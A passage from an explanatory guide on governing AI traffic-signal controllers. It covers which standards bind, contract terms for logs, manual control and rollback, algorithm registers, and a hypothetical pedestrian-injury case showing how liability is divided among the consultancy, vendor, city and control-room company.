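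A city can check whether the separation between a learned controller and its conflict monitor is working by counting the monitor's trips before and after installation, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. If the controller's requests cause no more faults than the old program's did, the separation is probably working. If the monitor tripped once a year before installation and trips twice a month afterward, the controller is placing more demands on it, and each demand is another chance for the monitor to fail.

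ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the TS 22440 series, which is meant to set requirements on the subject. In Europe, traffic signal hardware already has its own safety standards, EN 12675 and EN 50556.

| Document | Does it bind? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from the dates above |
| The Commission's draft guidelines | No |
| MUTCD | The "shall" rules do, through federal regulation and state law |
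| CISA and partners' principles | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, and it contains no requirements that a product could fail |
| NEMA TS 2, EN 12675 and EN 50556 | Where a law, specification or contract requires them |

### What a city can demand by contract

Contracts matter most where the law leaves gaps, such as in a town that no government has designated as critical. The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They are based on clauses that Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. They cover documentation, logs, human oversight and audits, but leave payment, acceptance and liability to the main contract. A city that relies on the model clauses alone may therefore have a right to the logs but no agreed way to restore its old system.

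| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Logs | The city owns all decision logs and can export them in an open format, without a fee, for three years |
| Test evidence | The vendor hands over failed tests as well as successful ones, with the software version and the simulator settings |
| Manual control | City staff can take over at the cabinet without a network connection or the vendor's help |
| Return to the old system | The previous program stays installed and tested, and the city can restore it at any time without penalty |
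| Updates | No new version runs until the city has approved its test results |
| Public notice | The city may publish the system's purpose, its limits, its results and every serious incident |

Some buyers already ask for parts of this. The Gurugram tender includes a manual mode, and the school in Wilbraham shows what can go wrong without a manual override. Vendors may object that test reports reveal trade secrets. A city can agree to keep the network's weights confidential, but it should not let vendors withhold data on how long people waited to cross.

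Algorithm registers are public lists of the automated systems a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in 2020. San José, California, lists software that gives buses priority at traffic signals. Britain's national recording standard is compulsory for central government departments but not for local councils, which run most traffic signals.

A useful register entry for a junction would name the vendor and the person responsible, list what the sensors record, and give the longest wait at each crossing and side street. It should also include a phone number for reporting faults. The same number should be on the signal pole, because a pedestrian who can't get a walk signal is unlikely to search the register.

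### Dividing responsibility for one failure

Suppose a consultancy builds a junction model in SUMO, and a vendor uses it to train a controller. A city buys the controller and hires a company to staff its control room. All four treat the system as high-risk.

One November afternoon in 2031, a crossing's push-button stops working at 16:10. The network treats the lack of a signal as nobody waiting. The safeguard that limits waiting times relies on the same button, so it never starts timing. At 16:40 the control room gets an alarm that the button has sent no signal for half an hour, and the operator leaves it for the morning maintenance list. At 17:25 a man who has waited six minutes crosses on red, and a car hits him and breaks his leg. The conflict monitor has found no fault, because there were no conflicting greens.

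| Party | What it did wrong | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Its simulated buttons never failed, and it did not tell the vendor | Description of the model |
| Vendor | It let the guard depend on the network's own sensor and never tested a dead button | Risk assessment and test reports |
| City | It accepted the system without testing a dead button | Acceptance report |
| Control-room company | It left an alarm at a busy crossing until morning | Alarm log and shift instructions |

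The vendor probably deserves the largest share of the blame. The guard was meant to protect people when the network failed, and only the vendor knew that both relied on the same button. The consultancy's share depends on what it promised. Article 25 requires vendors and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the vendor needs, and the Omnibus made breaches of that rule punishable by fines. SUMO's developers have no such duty, because the rule exempts free and open-source tools.

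Responsibility would shift if the facts were slightly different. If the vendor's manual had told the city to show a walk signal in every cycle whenever a button stopped sending input, and the city had turned this off to shorten queues, the city would be mainly responsible. If the vendor's alarm list had classed a failed button as routine, the operator would have been following instructions. If the city had retrained the network outside the vendor's documented plan, it could have become the legal "provider", with all the vendor's duties.

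The injured man can make a claim without settling any of this first. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. He can claim from the vendor without proving carelessness, though he must show that a defect caused the injury. Courts can presume the defect if the vendor withholds evidence or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. He may also have a claim against the city under national law. Crossing on red could reduce his compensation.

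The city must tell the vendor about the injury immediately, and the vendor has 15 days to report it. The vendor may not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation before it has informed the authorities, so it shouldn't send out a corrected guard that night. The control room should save the logs, switch the junction to a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle, and leave the learned controller as it was at 17:25.
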